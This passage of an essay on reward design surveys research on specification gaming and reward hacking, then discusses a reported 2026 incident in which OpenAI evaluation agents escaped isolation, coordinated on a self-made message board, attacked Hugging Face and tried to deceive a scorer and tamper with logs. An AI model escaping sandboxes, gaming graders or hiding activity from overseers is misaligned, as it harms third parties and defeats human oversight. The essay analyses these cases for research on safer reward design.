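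The participants could have used only a reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, since all the available algorithms could learn from that. But 97% of them added other rewards or penalties, and they tried 4.1 different reward functions on average.

Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it was also the best policy for the task. For 53% of participants, the two policies differed in at least one arrangement of food and water. One participant assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and 1 to being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking. An agent that does this gets 0.3 on most steps, whereas one that goes to eat eventually becomes thirsty at the food and gets −1 on every hungry step of the walk back. The participant had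 ranked the four states by how good each one was, as 83% of participants did at some point. Only 30% mentioned that the algorithm adds rewards up over time.

How well a reward works also depends on the learner. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions at two learning rates, which set how large each update is, and ranked the functions separately at each rate by how long the agents went without hunger. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.11, so a random pair of functions fell in the same order in both only about 55% of the time. Chance differences between runs may explain part of this, since each function had only ten runs per setting. But when the researchers repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times, the differences remained.

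They concluded that 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68%) had overfitted their reward to their own algorithm or settings. The test was rather easy to fail, since a participant failed if any earlier reward beat their final one by a set margin on at least one of three standard algorithms, even if the final one was better on the other two. But some of the gaps were very large. One participant rejected a reward under which one of the algorithms kept the agent free of hunger for 14% of all training steps, and submitted one under which the same algorithm did so for 0.1%.

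Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one to state the problem and one, treated as a setting of the algorithm, to help it learn. A designer can write the first without watching an agent. Here it gives 1 for each step without hunger. Finding a second reward that makes a particular algorithm learn quickly probably requires watching that algorithm.

### The best reward for a given learner

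Some recent work makes this loop part of the definition of the problem. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, define a reward design problem as

P = ⟨I, E, R, L, S⟩

I is the set of possible instructions, such as "push the package to the target". E is the set of environments, each with its observations, actions and dynamics but no reward. R contains the reward functions to choose from. L is the learning algorithm, which takes an environment and a reward function and returns a policy, and S scores how well a policy's behaviour follows an instruction. For a particular instruction I and environment E, the solution is

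R* ∈ arg max S(L(E, R), I), over all reward functions R

The best reward is the one whose trained policy best follows the instruction. This definition refers to behaviour through the trained policy, L(E, R), so the best reward may differ between learning algorithms.

The rewards here are short programs, so R* can be identified by its code as well as by the policy it produces, just as a key can be identified by the depths of its notches as well as by the door it opens. A claim about what a particular program rewards can be false. If R* meant only "the reward whose policy best follows the instruction", then "the policy follows the instruction because developers trained it on R*" would explain very little.

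Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent uses GPT-5 to search for such programs. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes four or eight candidate rewards. The system trains a policy on each candidate, and GPT-5 then watches videos of the results, scores every subtask between 0 and 1 and describes what went wrong. GPT-5 revises the candidate with the highest average score for the next round, and the search runs for five rounds. Like an adaptive curriculum, this loop responds to the policy, but it changes how the tasks are scored rather than the tasks themselves.

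In one task, a simulated humanoid had to push a package with its hands but leaned its torso against it instead. In response, GPT-5 multiplied the reward for moving the package by the smaller of the two hands' contact values, so pushing with only one hand, or neither, earned nothing for movement. This is design dependence, but the new rule, like DeepSeek's language reward, can be stated without mentioning the behaviour that prompted it.

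The researchers compared their system with Eureka, an earlier method that gives the language model only numerical results. On twelve tabletop tasks, their system's policies succeeded 90% of the time and Eureka's 87%. On four humanoid tasks, their system's policies succeeded slightly less often than Eureka's but scored 0.70 for following the instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for rewards written by people. In a separate test on two of the tasks, adding the video analysis to a version of Eureka raised this score from 0.35 to 0.82. Video analysis therefore seems to help a great deal, although the instruction-following scores came from another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, which judged videos and may share GPT-5's blind spots.

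Watching the resulting behaviour also has limits. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods of this kind and finds that further rounds of revision bring diminishing returns, probably because they mostly adjust coefficients. Two of the researchers rated videos of trained policies. Their judgements of whether the robot had completed its task had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's scores for robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 for tasks in which a robot cares for a patient. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see in a video, so a designer who revises a reward by watching may never correct a fault like this.

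### Reading a reward as evidence

If designers choose a reward because it leads to good behaviour in the setting they have in mind, the reward partly reflects that setting. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) use this link in *Inverse Reward Design* to infer what the designer intended. In their example, an engineer builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that optimises the reward as written drives straight through the lava.

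Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that she would value in the training setting:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × average of w*·φ(ξ)), over paths ξ drawn from π(ξ | w̃, M̃)

Here w̃ is the list of weights in the reward she wrote and w* the list in the reward she intended. M̃ is the training setting, and φ(ξ) counts the features of a path, such as its steps on grass, so w*·φ(ξ) is how much she really values that path. π(ξ | w̃, M̃) gives the paths she expects the robot to take if it has the written reward, and β measures how good she is at choosing. The robot then reverses the inference with Bayes' rule:

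P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) P(w*)

Suppose there are two possible rewards, one that ignores lava and one that penalises it. The robot considers each equally likely to be what Alice intended, and it always takes the best route for the reward it is given. If the training map has lava on the short route, that route is worth 5 to Alice if she doesn't mind lava and 1 if she does. A detour is worth 3 either way. With β = 1, if she doesn't mind lava, she writes the reward that ignores it with probability e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + e³), or 88%. If she does mind, the probability is e¹ ÷ (e¹ + e³), or 12%. A robot that receives this reward should lower its probability that she minds lava from 50% to 12%.

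If the training map has no lava, both rewards lead to the same route. Alice is then equally likely to write either one, whatever she wants, so the robot should keep its estimate at 50%. When it later finds lava on a short route, that route is worth 3 on average, the same as the detour, and a risk-averse robot takes the detour.

The robot receives the same reward in both cases, but what it should conclude about Alice's intentions depends on where she designed the reward and on what each reward she could have written would have led to there. Alice doesn't need to have watched a robot, as long as she could predict what it would do.

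Booth and colleagues' experiment supports the idea that rewards fit particular settings. 83% of the rewards participants submitted were correct when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% were correct when the two were in opposite corners. The experiment also suggests that β is too simple a description of human error. A low β represents a designer who makes random mistakes, but grading each state separately is a consistent mistake that someone who knew of it could correct for.

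Designers can make this inference more reliable by considering more settings. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people write a separate reward for each environment, and an algorithm combines these into a probability distribution over the reward they intended. It isn't obvious which environments to include. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) reports that a simulated self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road that a measure of difficulty had rated easy.

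### Whose answers the judges compared

A reward fitted to people's preferences depends on behaviour in another way, because people have to compare particular outputs. A model must have produced those outputs, though it need not be the policy that will later train on the reward, and the outputs determine what the reward can learn from the comparisons.

Suppose a reward model gives *a* points for every extra hundred words and *b* points for every extra correct fact. In each pair of answers the judges see, one is a hundred words longer and has one more correct fact, and the judges choose the longer answer 73% of the time. Under the usual formula for preferences, this implies *a* + *b* = 1. But a reward that counts only facts (*a* = 0, *b* = 1) and one that counts only length (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) fit these choices equally well. A policy that adds 300 words of padding would gain nothing under the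 first reward and three points under the second.

If a model that often padded its answers had written the pairs, the judges' choices would have distinguished the two rewards. The same preferences could therefore produce different reward functions, depending on which model wrote the answers.

*The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang, Abate and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem that a reward model can have low error on its own data while a policy trained on it has high regret, meaning that it falls far short of the best achievable return under the true reward. The paper attributes this mainly to the policy's outputs changing during training and moving away from the data the reward model learned from. It also proves that sufficiently low expected error does guarantee low regret in the worst case.

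Refitting the reward to new comparisons partway through a run makes it more accurate for the policy's current behaviour, but the final reward then depends on the policies produced earlier in the run.

### A guarantee that needs no observation

Designers can also add some kinds of help for the learner without watching anything. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a designer can add

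F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to any reward without changing which policies are best. Φ is a *potential*, a number that the designer assigns to each state, and the designer may choose any numbers at all. The reason is that almost everything cancels when the additions are summed over an attempt that runs from s₀ to s_T:

Σ γᵗF(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero where attempts end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect where it starts, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount. In Brandon's terms, this alters the ecological environment but not the selective one.

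Suppose a robot starts three steps from its goal, γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal. Each step towards the goal earns an extra point and each step away loses one, so every route to the goal, however long, earns exactly three extra points in total. If the designer had rewarded steps towards the goal without penalising steps away, the robot could have collected points forever by pacing back and forth.

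The proof covers every policy, so it doesn't require observing any of them. It shows that even a bad choice of potential can't change which policy is best, but it doesn't show which policy training will find. A designer may still need trial and error to choose a potential that helps a particular learner. If attempts stop after a fixed number of steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) may remain and slightly favour policies that end in states with a high potential.

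The guarantee also doesn't repair a reward that was wrong to begin with. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, used a potential to guide a simulated cleaning robot towards dirt. The underlying reward counted the cells that didn't look dirty to a sensor, and the robot learned to hide dirt under a rug. Osei then added a penalty for the tricks the robot had found. But Osei had put the rug in the environment deliberately and could have written the penalty before training anything, so the example doesn't establish design dependence.

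### Preferences about imagined outcomes

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tests more directly whether someone can specify a whole reward without seeing any behaviour in the environment. The method begins with a short description of the task and of what the agent can observe. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss what people might care about and turn it into a few measurable features. For pandemic policy, these might include the share of people in a critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The models also estimate a plausible range for each feature's total over a whole attempt.

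The method then invents outcomes by choosing totals at random from these ranges. A judge compares two of them at a time, for example fewer critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under a looser one. The two outcomes differ in at most two features, and the method chooses the pairs it is still most uncertain about. It fits a weight for each feature to the judge's answers, and the weighted sum of the features is the reward. Some of the invented outcomes may be physically impossible, but comparing them can still show how the judge weighs one feature against another.

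Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the method on pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two target rewards for each. They measured how closely the learned reward's ranking of 500 real trajectories matched the target's. In one version, the judge was a language model with a written description of the target like one a careful person might produce. For an insulin target that emphasised health risks, the rank correlation was 0.85 (agreement on the order of roughly 92% of pairs), compared with 0.27 (about 64%) when a language model wrote the reward directly from the same description. These are averages over only three runs, and the lower correlation has a standard error of 0.29. For one traffic target, the method did worse than writing the reward directly.

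Writing the reward directly worked very well when the objective was simple. One traffic target was the average speed of all the vehicles, and the language model used a detailed description of it to write a reward that ranked the trajectories perfectly. How much a designer can do without observing the resulting behaviour therefore depends partly on how complicated the objective is.

Another version of the experiment used preferences based on the target reward. Learning a reward this way took no more preferences than methods that learned from real trajectories, and often fewer. But the target reward could not score imagined outcomes directly, so the researchers fitted a substitute judge to the same real trajectories they later used for evaluation. The learned reward was therefore not entirely independent of the behaviour used to test it. The version with a language model as judge avoids this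 problem.

No person judged any of the imagined outcomes, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't train a policy on any of the learned rewards. The evaluation trajectories came from policies learning from the target reward, and a policy trained on the learned reward might reach quite different situations. So high agreement on these trajectories doesn't rule out the mismatch that Fluri and colleagues describe. The experiment shows that people can specify a fairly accurate reward without watching a policy, but it doesn't yet show that training on that reward would produce a good policy.

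The method also fits the middle view well. Its judge compares possible outcomes, and neither the features nor the weights refer to what a policy later did.

### Whether the history matters once the reward exists

Suppose two developers have identical reward files, one written in an afternoon and the other after fifty rounds of training and revision. Any given policy has the same expected return under both files, and two training runs that are otherwise identical will produce the same weights. How the reward was developed therefore doesn't affect what the reward is or what training on it does.

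How a designer arrived at a reward may affect whether it still works in a new setting. Suppose that 20% of the rewards a designer writes are sound and always pass a check in the training setting, and that faulty ones pass 10% of the time. A reward that passes then has a 71% chance of being sound. This is true even if the designer discarded many failures first, as long as each attempt is drawn independently from the same mixture. But if the designer revises faulty rewards until they look right in the check, so that half of them pass, the chance falls to 33%. Revision could also make faulty rewards sound, as it seems to have done with the humanoid and the package, so a long history of revision isn't always a bad sign.

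The history is useful because it is evidence about things the file doesn't contain, such as which settings the designers considered and which learner the reward was tuned for. Developers wouldn't need it if they knew exactly what the designers intended and how the policy would behave in the new setting, but they rarely know either.

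## Whether specification gaming can be defined and foreseen before it happens

Developers usually discover specification gaming when a trained policy does something they didn't want. They then blame the specification, which they wrote before that policy existed. If the specification was faulty from the start, someone should be able to describe the fault without mentioning what the policy did. Otherwise, saying that the policy gamed a bad reward only means that the developers disliked the result.

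### A definition that needs no training run

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a definition that meets this demand. They compare the proxy reward with a true reward, which expresses the intended objective. The two are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

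Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Suppose there are three policies:

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 |
| Lazy | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Exploit | 0 | 2 |

If the set contains only the honest and lazy policies, the proxy is unhackable because it ranks them correctly. Adding the exploit makes the proxy hackable, because switching from honest to exploit raises the proxy return from 1 to 2 and lowers the true return from 1 to 0. The reward code is the same in both cases, and neither involves any training. The middle view requires this kind of description.

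A proxy reward can omit some of what a person values and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a person who wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a set of cleaned rooms that scores higher than another is never worth less to the person. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the person values the second option twice as much.

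Skalse and colleagues also stress that hackability under this definition is far from a guarantee that training will find the exploit. They cite an experiment by Pan and others, who wrote imperfect proxies for nine settings and found that optimising them led to hacking in five.

### Large and small sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, roughly a policy together with every policy whose probabilities are only slightly different. The set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions with any probabilities, is one example. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

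A small example shows why mixing policies has this effect. Suppose an honest policy has true and proxy returns of 1, an idle policy has returns of 0, and a third policy does useful work that the proxy doesn't register, so its true return is 0.6 and its proxy return is 0. The proxy ranks no pair of these in the wrong order. Now add a policy that acts honestly 20% of the time and is otherwise idle, so both its returns are 0.2. Switching to it from the third policy raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.2 but lowers the true return from 0.6 to 0.2. If every mixture of honest and idle is available, the proxy avoids all such reversals only if it gives the third policy a return of exactly 0.6.

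It doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that almost always choose the same action in a given state, because both sets also contain open sets.

When the set of policies is finite, though, any true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and doesn't score them all the same. In the table above, one such proxy gives 1 to the honest policy and 0 to the other two. It ties the lazy and exploit policies, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, which is that the policies' visit counts (how often each one takes each action in each state) must not all lie on a single line. If the set contains only two policies and their exact midpoint, for example, any reward that ties two of them ties all three.

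The theorem about open sets is probably the better guide to the rewards that people actually write. Strictly speaking, the finite result applies to real networks, because a network with 16-bit weights can represent only a finite number of policies. But that result guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and the proxy might rank policies exactly as the true reward does except for a single tie. Nobody has a method for finding a suitable proxy for a language model without already knowing the true reward.

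Both results depend on a definition of hackability that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls "particularly strict". A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward, however small the loss and however unlikely the policies. Skalse and colleagues admit that this may be too strict. A dishwashing reward would give a low score to a robot that ignored the dishes and solved climate change, but a robot is unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes.

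A claim that a proxy is unhackable, however, may cover very few policies. The proof of unhackability in *Repairing Reward Functions* compares only a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. Readers need to know which policies such a claim covers before relying on it.

### A flawed reward or a loose environment

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour from the work of over 100 researchers. It divides specification gaming into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward is wrong, and the learner scores well while following the task's intended rules. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but the environment allows something its designers thought they had ruled out.

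Two of the cases come from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark of small battles in the computer game StarCraft II in which a separate learner controls each unit in an army. The designers rewarded the learners for reducing enemy units' hit points or shield points. But the shields of the Protoss, one of the game's races, recharge over time. Instead of killing Protoss units when they could, the learners let the shields recover and then shot at the units again.

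Anyone who knew both the reward and the rule that shields recharge could have worked out this fault on paper before training. Suppose an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points. Killing it straight away earns 150 points, while letting its shields recharge fully three times before killing it earns 300. The reward has the same defect as one that gives a robot points for stepping towards its goal but takes none away for stepping back.

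The other case comes from Jakob Foerster, who was involved in early experiments with the benchmark. Rewards were rising, and the researchers thought the learners were getting better at fighting. When they looked at the battles, they saw that the units had run outside the area where the learners controlled them. There, StarCraft's built-in computer player, a fairly good fighter, took over. The reward favoured winning, as intended, so the learners were rewarded for battles that the built-in player won.

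The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in player no longer took over. Dharna and colleagues note that the case would have counted as a flawed reward if the researchers had instead penalised the learners for leaving. The classification therefore depends partly on which repair the designers chose, which is a weakness if the aim is to describe the fault independently of how it was fixed. Skalse and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it uses a policy's return, which depends on both the reward and the environment.

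The same reward can also be harmless in one environment and hackable in another. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a learner scored about 20% more than human players by circling in a lagoon and hitting targets that kept reappearing, without finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues think it probably would not have learned to do this on a course with no lagoon.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines the counterpart of hackability for mistakes about the environment. It holds the reward constant and compares two transition models, which give the probability of each next state. The models are *exploitable* if π scores higher than π′ under one and lower under the other. The paper is mainly about agents that plan with an inaccurate model, but the definition also fits designers who have the wrong environment in mind. The StarCraft designers, for example, thought leaving the battle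 gained nothing, but in the actual software it won.

For large sets of policies, the paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable unless the two models rank the policies identically or one of them ranks no policy above another. Even for a finite set, there may be no usable model that is wrong in some respects but never reverses a ranking. Designers who know their model of an environment is slightly wrong therefore can't assume the error is harmless.

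### A gap built in beforehand

In a small enough environment, a designer can measure the gap between proxy and true reward before training. Osei's cleaning robot, which learned to hide dirt under a rug, moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one containing a bin. It can carry one unit of dirt at a time. Its proxy score, the number of cells that look like clean floor, starts at 20 and can reach 24. Picking up dirt raises the score, and so does covering it. The true reward is 1 for each unit of dirt that reaches the bin.

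Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them for 40 steps on 20 random layouts. The policy that hid dirt finished with an average proxy score of 24.0 and a true reward of 0. The one that carried dirt to the bin finished with an average proxy score of 23.9 and a true reward of 3.6. On these averages, switching from cleaning to hiding raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 3.6, so the rewards are hackable.

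But a difference of 0.1 is within the noise. If the two policies had tied exactly, this pair would have counted as unhackable under the definition, even though the proxy would have given a learner no reason to clean. In training, speed probably favours hiding dirt, which requires no trips to the bin, because Osei's learners discounted later rewards.

After 500 attempts, a network trained on the proxy had a policy that scored 23, covered two cells and delivered nothing. Osei then trained another network with a penalty of two points for each unit of dirt it covered or still carried at the end. After 800 attempts, its policy also scored 23, but it covered nothing and delivered two units. The penalty may not fully explain the improvement, because half of each training batch for this network came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Both networks trained on a single layout.

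The most useful result is an equation that Osei derived from the rules:

gain in proxy score = units delivered + units hidden or abandoned

It holds because every unit that stops looking dirty ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's grip. A designer who stops each attempt before the robot can hide or abandon more than K units therefore knows that the true reward will be at least the gain in proxy score minus K. This bound applies to every policy, including ones nobody has thought of.

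Osei's figures are not fully consistent. A final score of 23 is a gain of three, but the check of the equation lists a gain of two for the network without the penalty. For the network with the penalty, the check lists two units delivered and one abandoned, although the discussion says that network's policy abandons none. These discrepancies cast doubt on the reported runs but not on the equation, which depends only on the rules. In this environment, a person can list everything that can happen to a unit of dirt.

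### An environment larger than its designers thought

OpenAI had no such list for the cybersecurity evaluations it ran in July 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

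The evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. There were about 1,200 agents, according to Greenblatt's summary of an outside investigation (2026). They were supposed to work separately, but they had set up a shared message board. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task, and they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

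Most of that effort did not raise the agents' scores, so it was useless even as gaming. The agents had read in public material about ExploitGym that the grader also checks whether a solution used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and most agents already had the correct answer when they continued attacking Hugging Face. Someone who had only a complete description of OpenAI's grader would have expected them to stop much earlier, because explaining why they went on also requires knowing what they had read.

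Because this was an evaluation, its scores did not train the model and can't explain how it acquired these habits. OpenAI reports that during earlier training runs, in May and June, agents exchanged messages and reached the internet, although the developers had enabled neither in many of the environments. In one run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to what happened in July.

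There is less outside evidence about the training than about the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, a period that excludes the training runs.

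### Whether behaviour revealed the environment or enlarged it

The security flaws were in the software before any agent used them, and a human engineer could have found them without running a model. OpenAI thought it had specified a closed environment, but on this view the transition probabilities of the system it was running had always included a route out. Policies that used this route already had an expected return, as did policies that ran off the StarCraft battlefield. The dependence on behaviour is evidential, because OpenAI learned what its environment was from what the agents did in it.

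An older case from Dharna and colleagues' collection supports this reading. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a steady oscillating signal. They deliberately left out capacitors, which such circuits normally need to keep time. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio receiver, amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory instead of generating its own. Those signals were present before any circuit evolved, although the researchers would hardly have thought to list them as part of the task.

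The message board doesn't fit this reading so well, because it didn't exist until agents made it, and the first note dates from 12 May. Later agents found requests for help, discoveries and access that others had already obtained, so two agents with the same task could start in different surroundings depending on what earlier agents had done. Lewontin's coupled equations describe this kind of causal dependence.

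OpenAI's repairs in early July show the difference between the two readings. Rebuilding the affected system happened to erase the message board, and by 8 July agents had made a new one by a different method. The agents wrote the messages, but the system made it possible to leave them both before and after the repair. One could have stated that possibility as a rule, "other agents can read anything an agent writes here", before any agent had written anything.

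So the agents revealed the openings and created much of what later agents found there. Neither fact rules out defining the environment without reference to behaviour. Lewontin's followers might reply that the openings became relevant only once a model could use them, as stones became relevant to thrushes that ate snails. That is true of the selection pressures on a particular model. But on the middle view, an opening belongs to the selective environment as soon as the set of policies includes one that benefits from it, even if no model has yet learned to use it.

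The more serious difficulty for independent specification is practical. Once an agent can reach the internet, what happens next depends on other companies' servers and the people who run them. Hugging Face's staff could notice an attack and respond, and its systems could change for reasons unrelated to OpenAI. Developers can't determine any of this before a run or store a hash of it. A specification made up of files and code is complete only if the barriers around the agent hold, and OpenAI learned from the agents that they did not.

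### What designers can foresee

Marklund and colleagues argue that designers can usually patch a reward to exclude a failure they know about, but there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. In March 2026 they described a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests, so it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator to keep passing. Four months later, real agents were trying to deceive a scorer and tamper with logs. Marklund and colleagues had foreseen this kind of failure, but not the flaws, the message board or the company that the agents would attack.

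Their main theorem puts a lower limit on how much information about the designers' preferences a safe reward must contain:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is found by taking, for each outcome, the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might be in; p is the highest of these averages. D measures the gap between acceptable performance and what an agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary reward. If acceptable performance is 0.5 and maximising an arbitrary reward achieves 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With this D and a p of one in a million, a safe reward must contain at least 2.3 million bits about what the designers want.

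A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so people who express their preferences only through such choices would have to make at least 2.3 million of them. That is far more than the 66,000 pairs used for DeepSeek's helpfulness reward, but still feasible. Marklund and colleagues get a much larger figure by supposing that it might take terabytes to specify one outcome and that a safe reward would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Whether the task is impossible or just takes a lot of work depends on quantities like these, which nobody has measured.

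The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, since a single instruction such as "Do not enter other people's computers" excludes an enormous number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues partly allow for this by grouping outcomes that have the same value, and they argue that each group might be as hard to reach as a single outcome. This seems doubtful for some groups, such as the outcomes in which the agent stops and reports that it couldn't do the task. An agent can nearly always do that, so p is close to 1 for this group and the limit falls to a few bits.

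OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that no model had solved. A designer could have rewarded honest reports of failure without predicting any of the exploits. But if that reward were too large, a policy could learn to collect it by giving up on every task.

Designers can also limit how hard an agent optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, optimising some proxy that contains very little information will still improve on the agent's original behaviour if the agent stays close enough to it. For example, suppose an agent initially chooses the lazy policy 90% of the time, the honest one 9.9% and the exploit 0.1%. Optimisation multiplies each share by e^(λ × proxy return) and then rescales the shares to add up to one, so a larger λ means stronger optimisation. The average true return is 0.37 when λ is 0, rises to 0.58 when λ is 3, and falls below 0.01 when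 λ is 10. Someone who checked the true return only up to λ = 3 would see a proxy that worked well.

Whether an agent games its reward also depends on what it has already learned. Dharna and colleagues describe how OpenAI researchers trained networks to play the building game Minecraft. A glitch made an item appear in the player's inventory that the player had not made, and the reward counted this as success. A network that had first learned from a broad collection of human play exploited the glitch, while one that had learned only from the opening minutes of games did not. The game and the reward were the same for both, so even a designer who knew about the glitch could not have predicted from the game and reward alone which network would use it.

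In OpenAI's case, some of the warning came from behaviour. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of its teams had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response on 5 July did not know about the message board. Even so, one of the outside investigators titled a personal account of the events *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. OpenAI later searched its training records with a monitor it had improved using what it learned from the incident. This monitor found the rise in cheating, but in July it did not yet have instructions on what to look for.

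## Whether the specification settles what training selects for

Even if developers close every loophole in a reward, so that only the answers they want can earn it, they may still not know what training has taught the model. A coding model that passes its tests honestly may have learned to write correct code, or to do whatever a grader seems likely to approve, and both habits could earn the same reward throughout training. "Training selected for correct code" is therefore a stronger claim than "training rewarded correct code". Philosophers of biology have debated what could make the stronger kind of claim true.

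### Selection of and selection for

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* things from selection *for* properties. His example was a toy tube containing balls of several sizes. Discs with holes divide the tube, and the holes get smaller towards the bottom, so only the smallest balls fall all the way. Suppose that these balls are all green and the others are not. The toy has selected green balls, but it has selected for smallness, because size determines which balls fit through the holes. Repainting a ball would not change how far it falls.

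Lewontin's example of the biting rats, in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, shows that choosing the selection criterion oneself doesn't settle what is selected for. Some laboratory rats bite the technician who picks them up by the tail. An experimenter counts the bites, calls the count "aggressivity", breeds from the rats with the highest or lowest counts, and reports having selected for more or less aggression. But the rats that bite most may simply have the most sensitive tails. In that case, breeding from the biters selected for both sensitive tails and biting, since both help to cause a rat to be chosen, and may not have changed the rats' temper. One way to check would be to pick the rats up round the body.

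The criterion is as clear as any reward function, but which cause of biting increases depends on how the first rats differed. Suppose a rat's bite count is the sum of two independently inherited contributions, one from tail sensitivity and one from temper, and that the contribution from tail sensitivity has nine times the variance. Breeding from the biters then raises that contribution about nine times as fast as the one from temper. If the first rats had all had equally sensitive tails, the same criterion would have changed only temper.

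### Traits that always occur together

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini thought that the theory of natural selection could not support Sober's distinction. Fodor published the argument in 2007, and the two expanded it in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Polar bears are white and match their surroundings. In the Arctic these traits occur together, so any bear that gains from one also has the other. They argued that to favour one trait over the other, selection would have to be sensitive to cases that never arise, such as a white bear in a green forest. In their view, a process could be sensitive to such cases only if it involved a mind or suitable laws of nature, and natural selection involves neither.

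Most critics replied that causes are enough to distinguish the trait selected for from traits that merely accompany it. The philosopher Simon Blackburn pointed out that two traits can always occur together while only one produces the advantage. If a white bear would starve on dark rock because seals could see it coming, then the bear benefits from matching its surroundings, and whiteness helps only where there is snow. Biologists can often test such claims by experiment, as they have with the colour of peppered moths.

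Fodor agreed that there is a fact about which trait causes success, and that scientists can discover it. He objected that the theory of natural selection doesn't identify that trait. This objection is much weaker than it first appears. The germ theory of disease doesn't identify which germ causes cholera either, and doctors don't consider that a flaw in the theory.

He also allowed that a breeder's mind could make the distinction where nature could not, but the rat example suggests otherwise. Lewontin's experimenter intends to select for aggression, but if sensitive tails cause the biting, that intention doesn't make aggression the trait that breeding favours. Likewise, a developer's intention to select for a trait doesn't make it the one that training favours.

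In his reply to Sober, Fodor accepted the distinction for the toy, because the toy's mechanism determines what would happen to a ball of any size and colour, but he denied that the theory of natural selection specifies a comparable mechanism. A programmed reward does specify one. If every correct answer in a training run was also long, a developer could test the checker on a short correct answer and a long wrong one to see which scored. So even by Fodor's standard, the specification determines which property of an output earned the reward.

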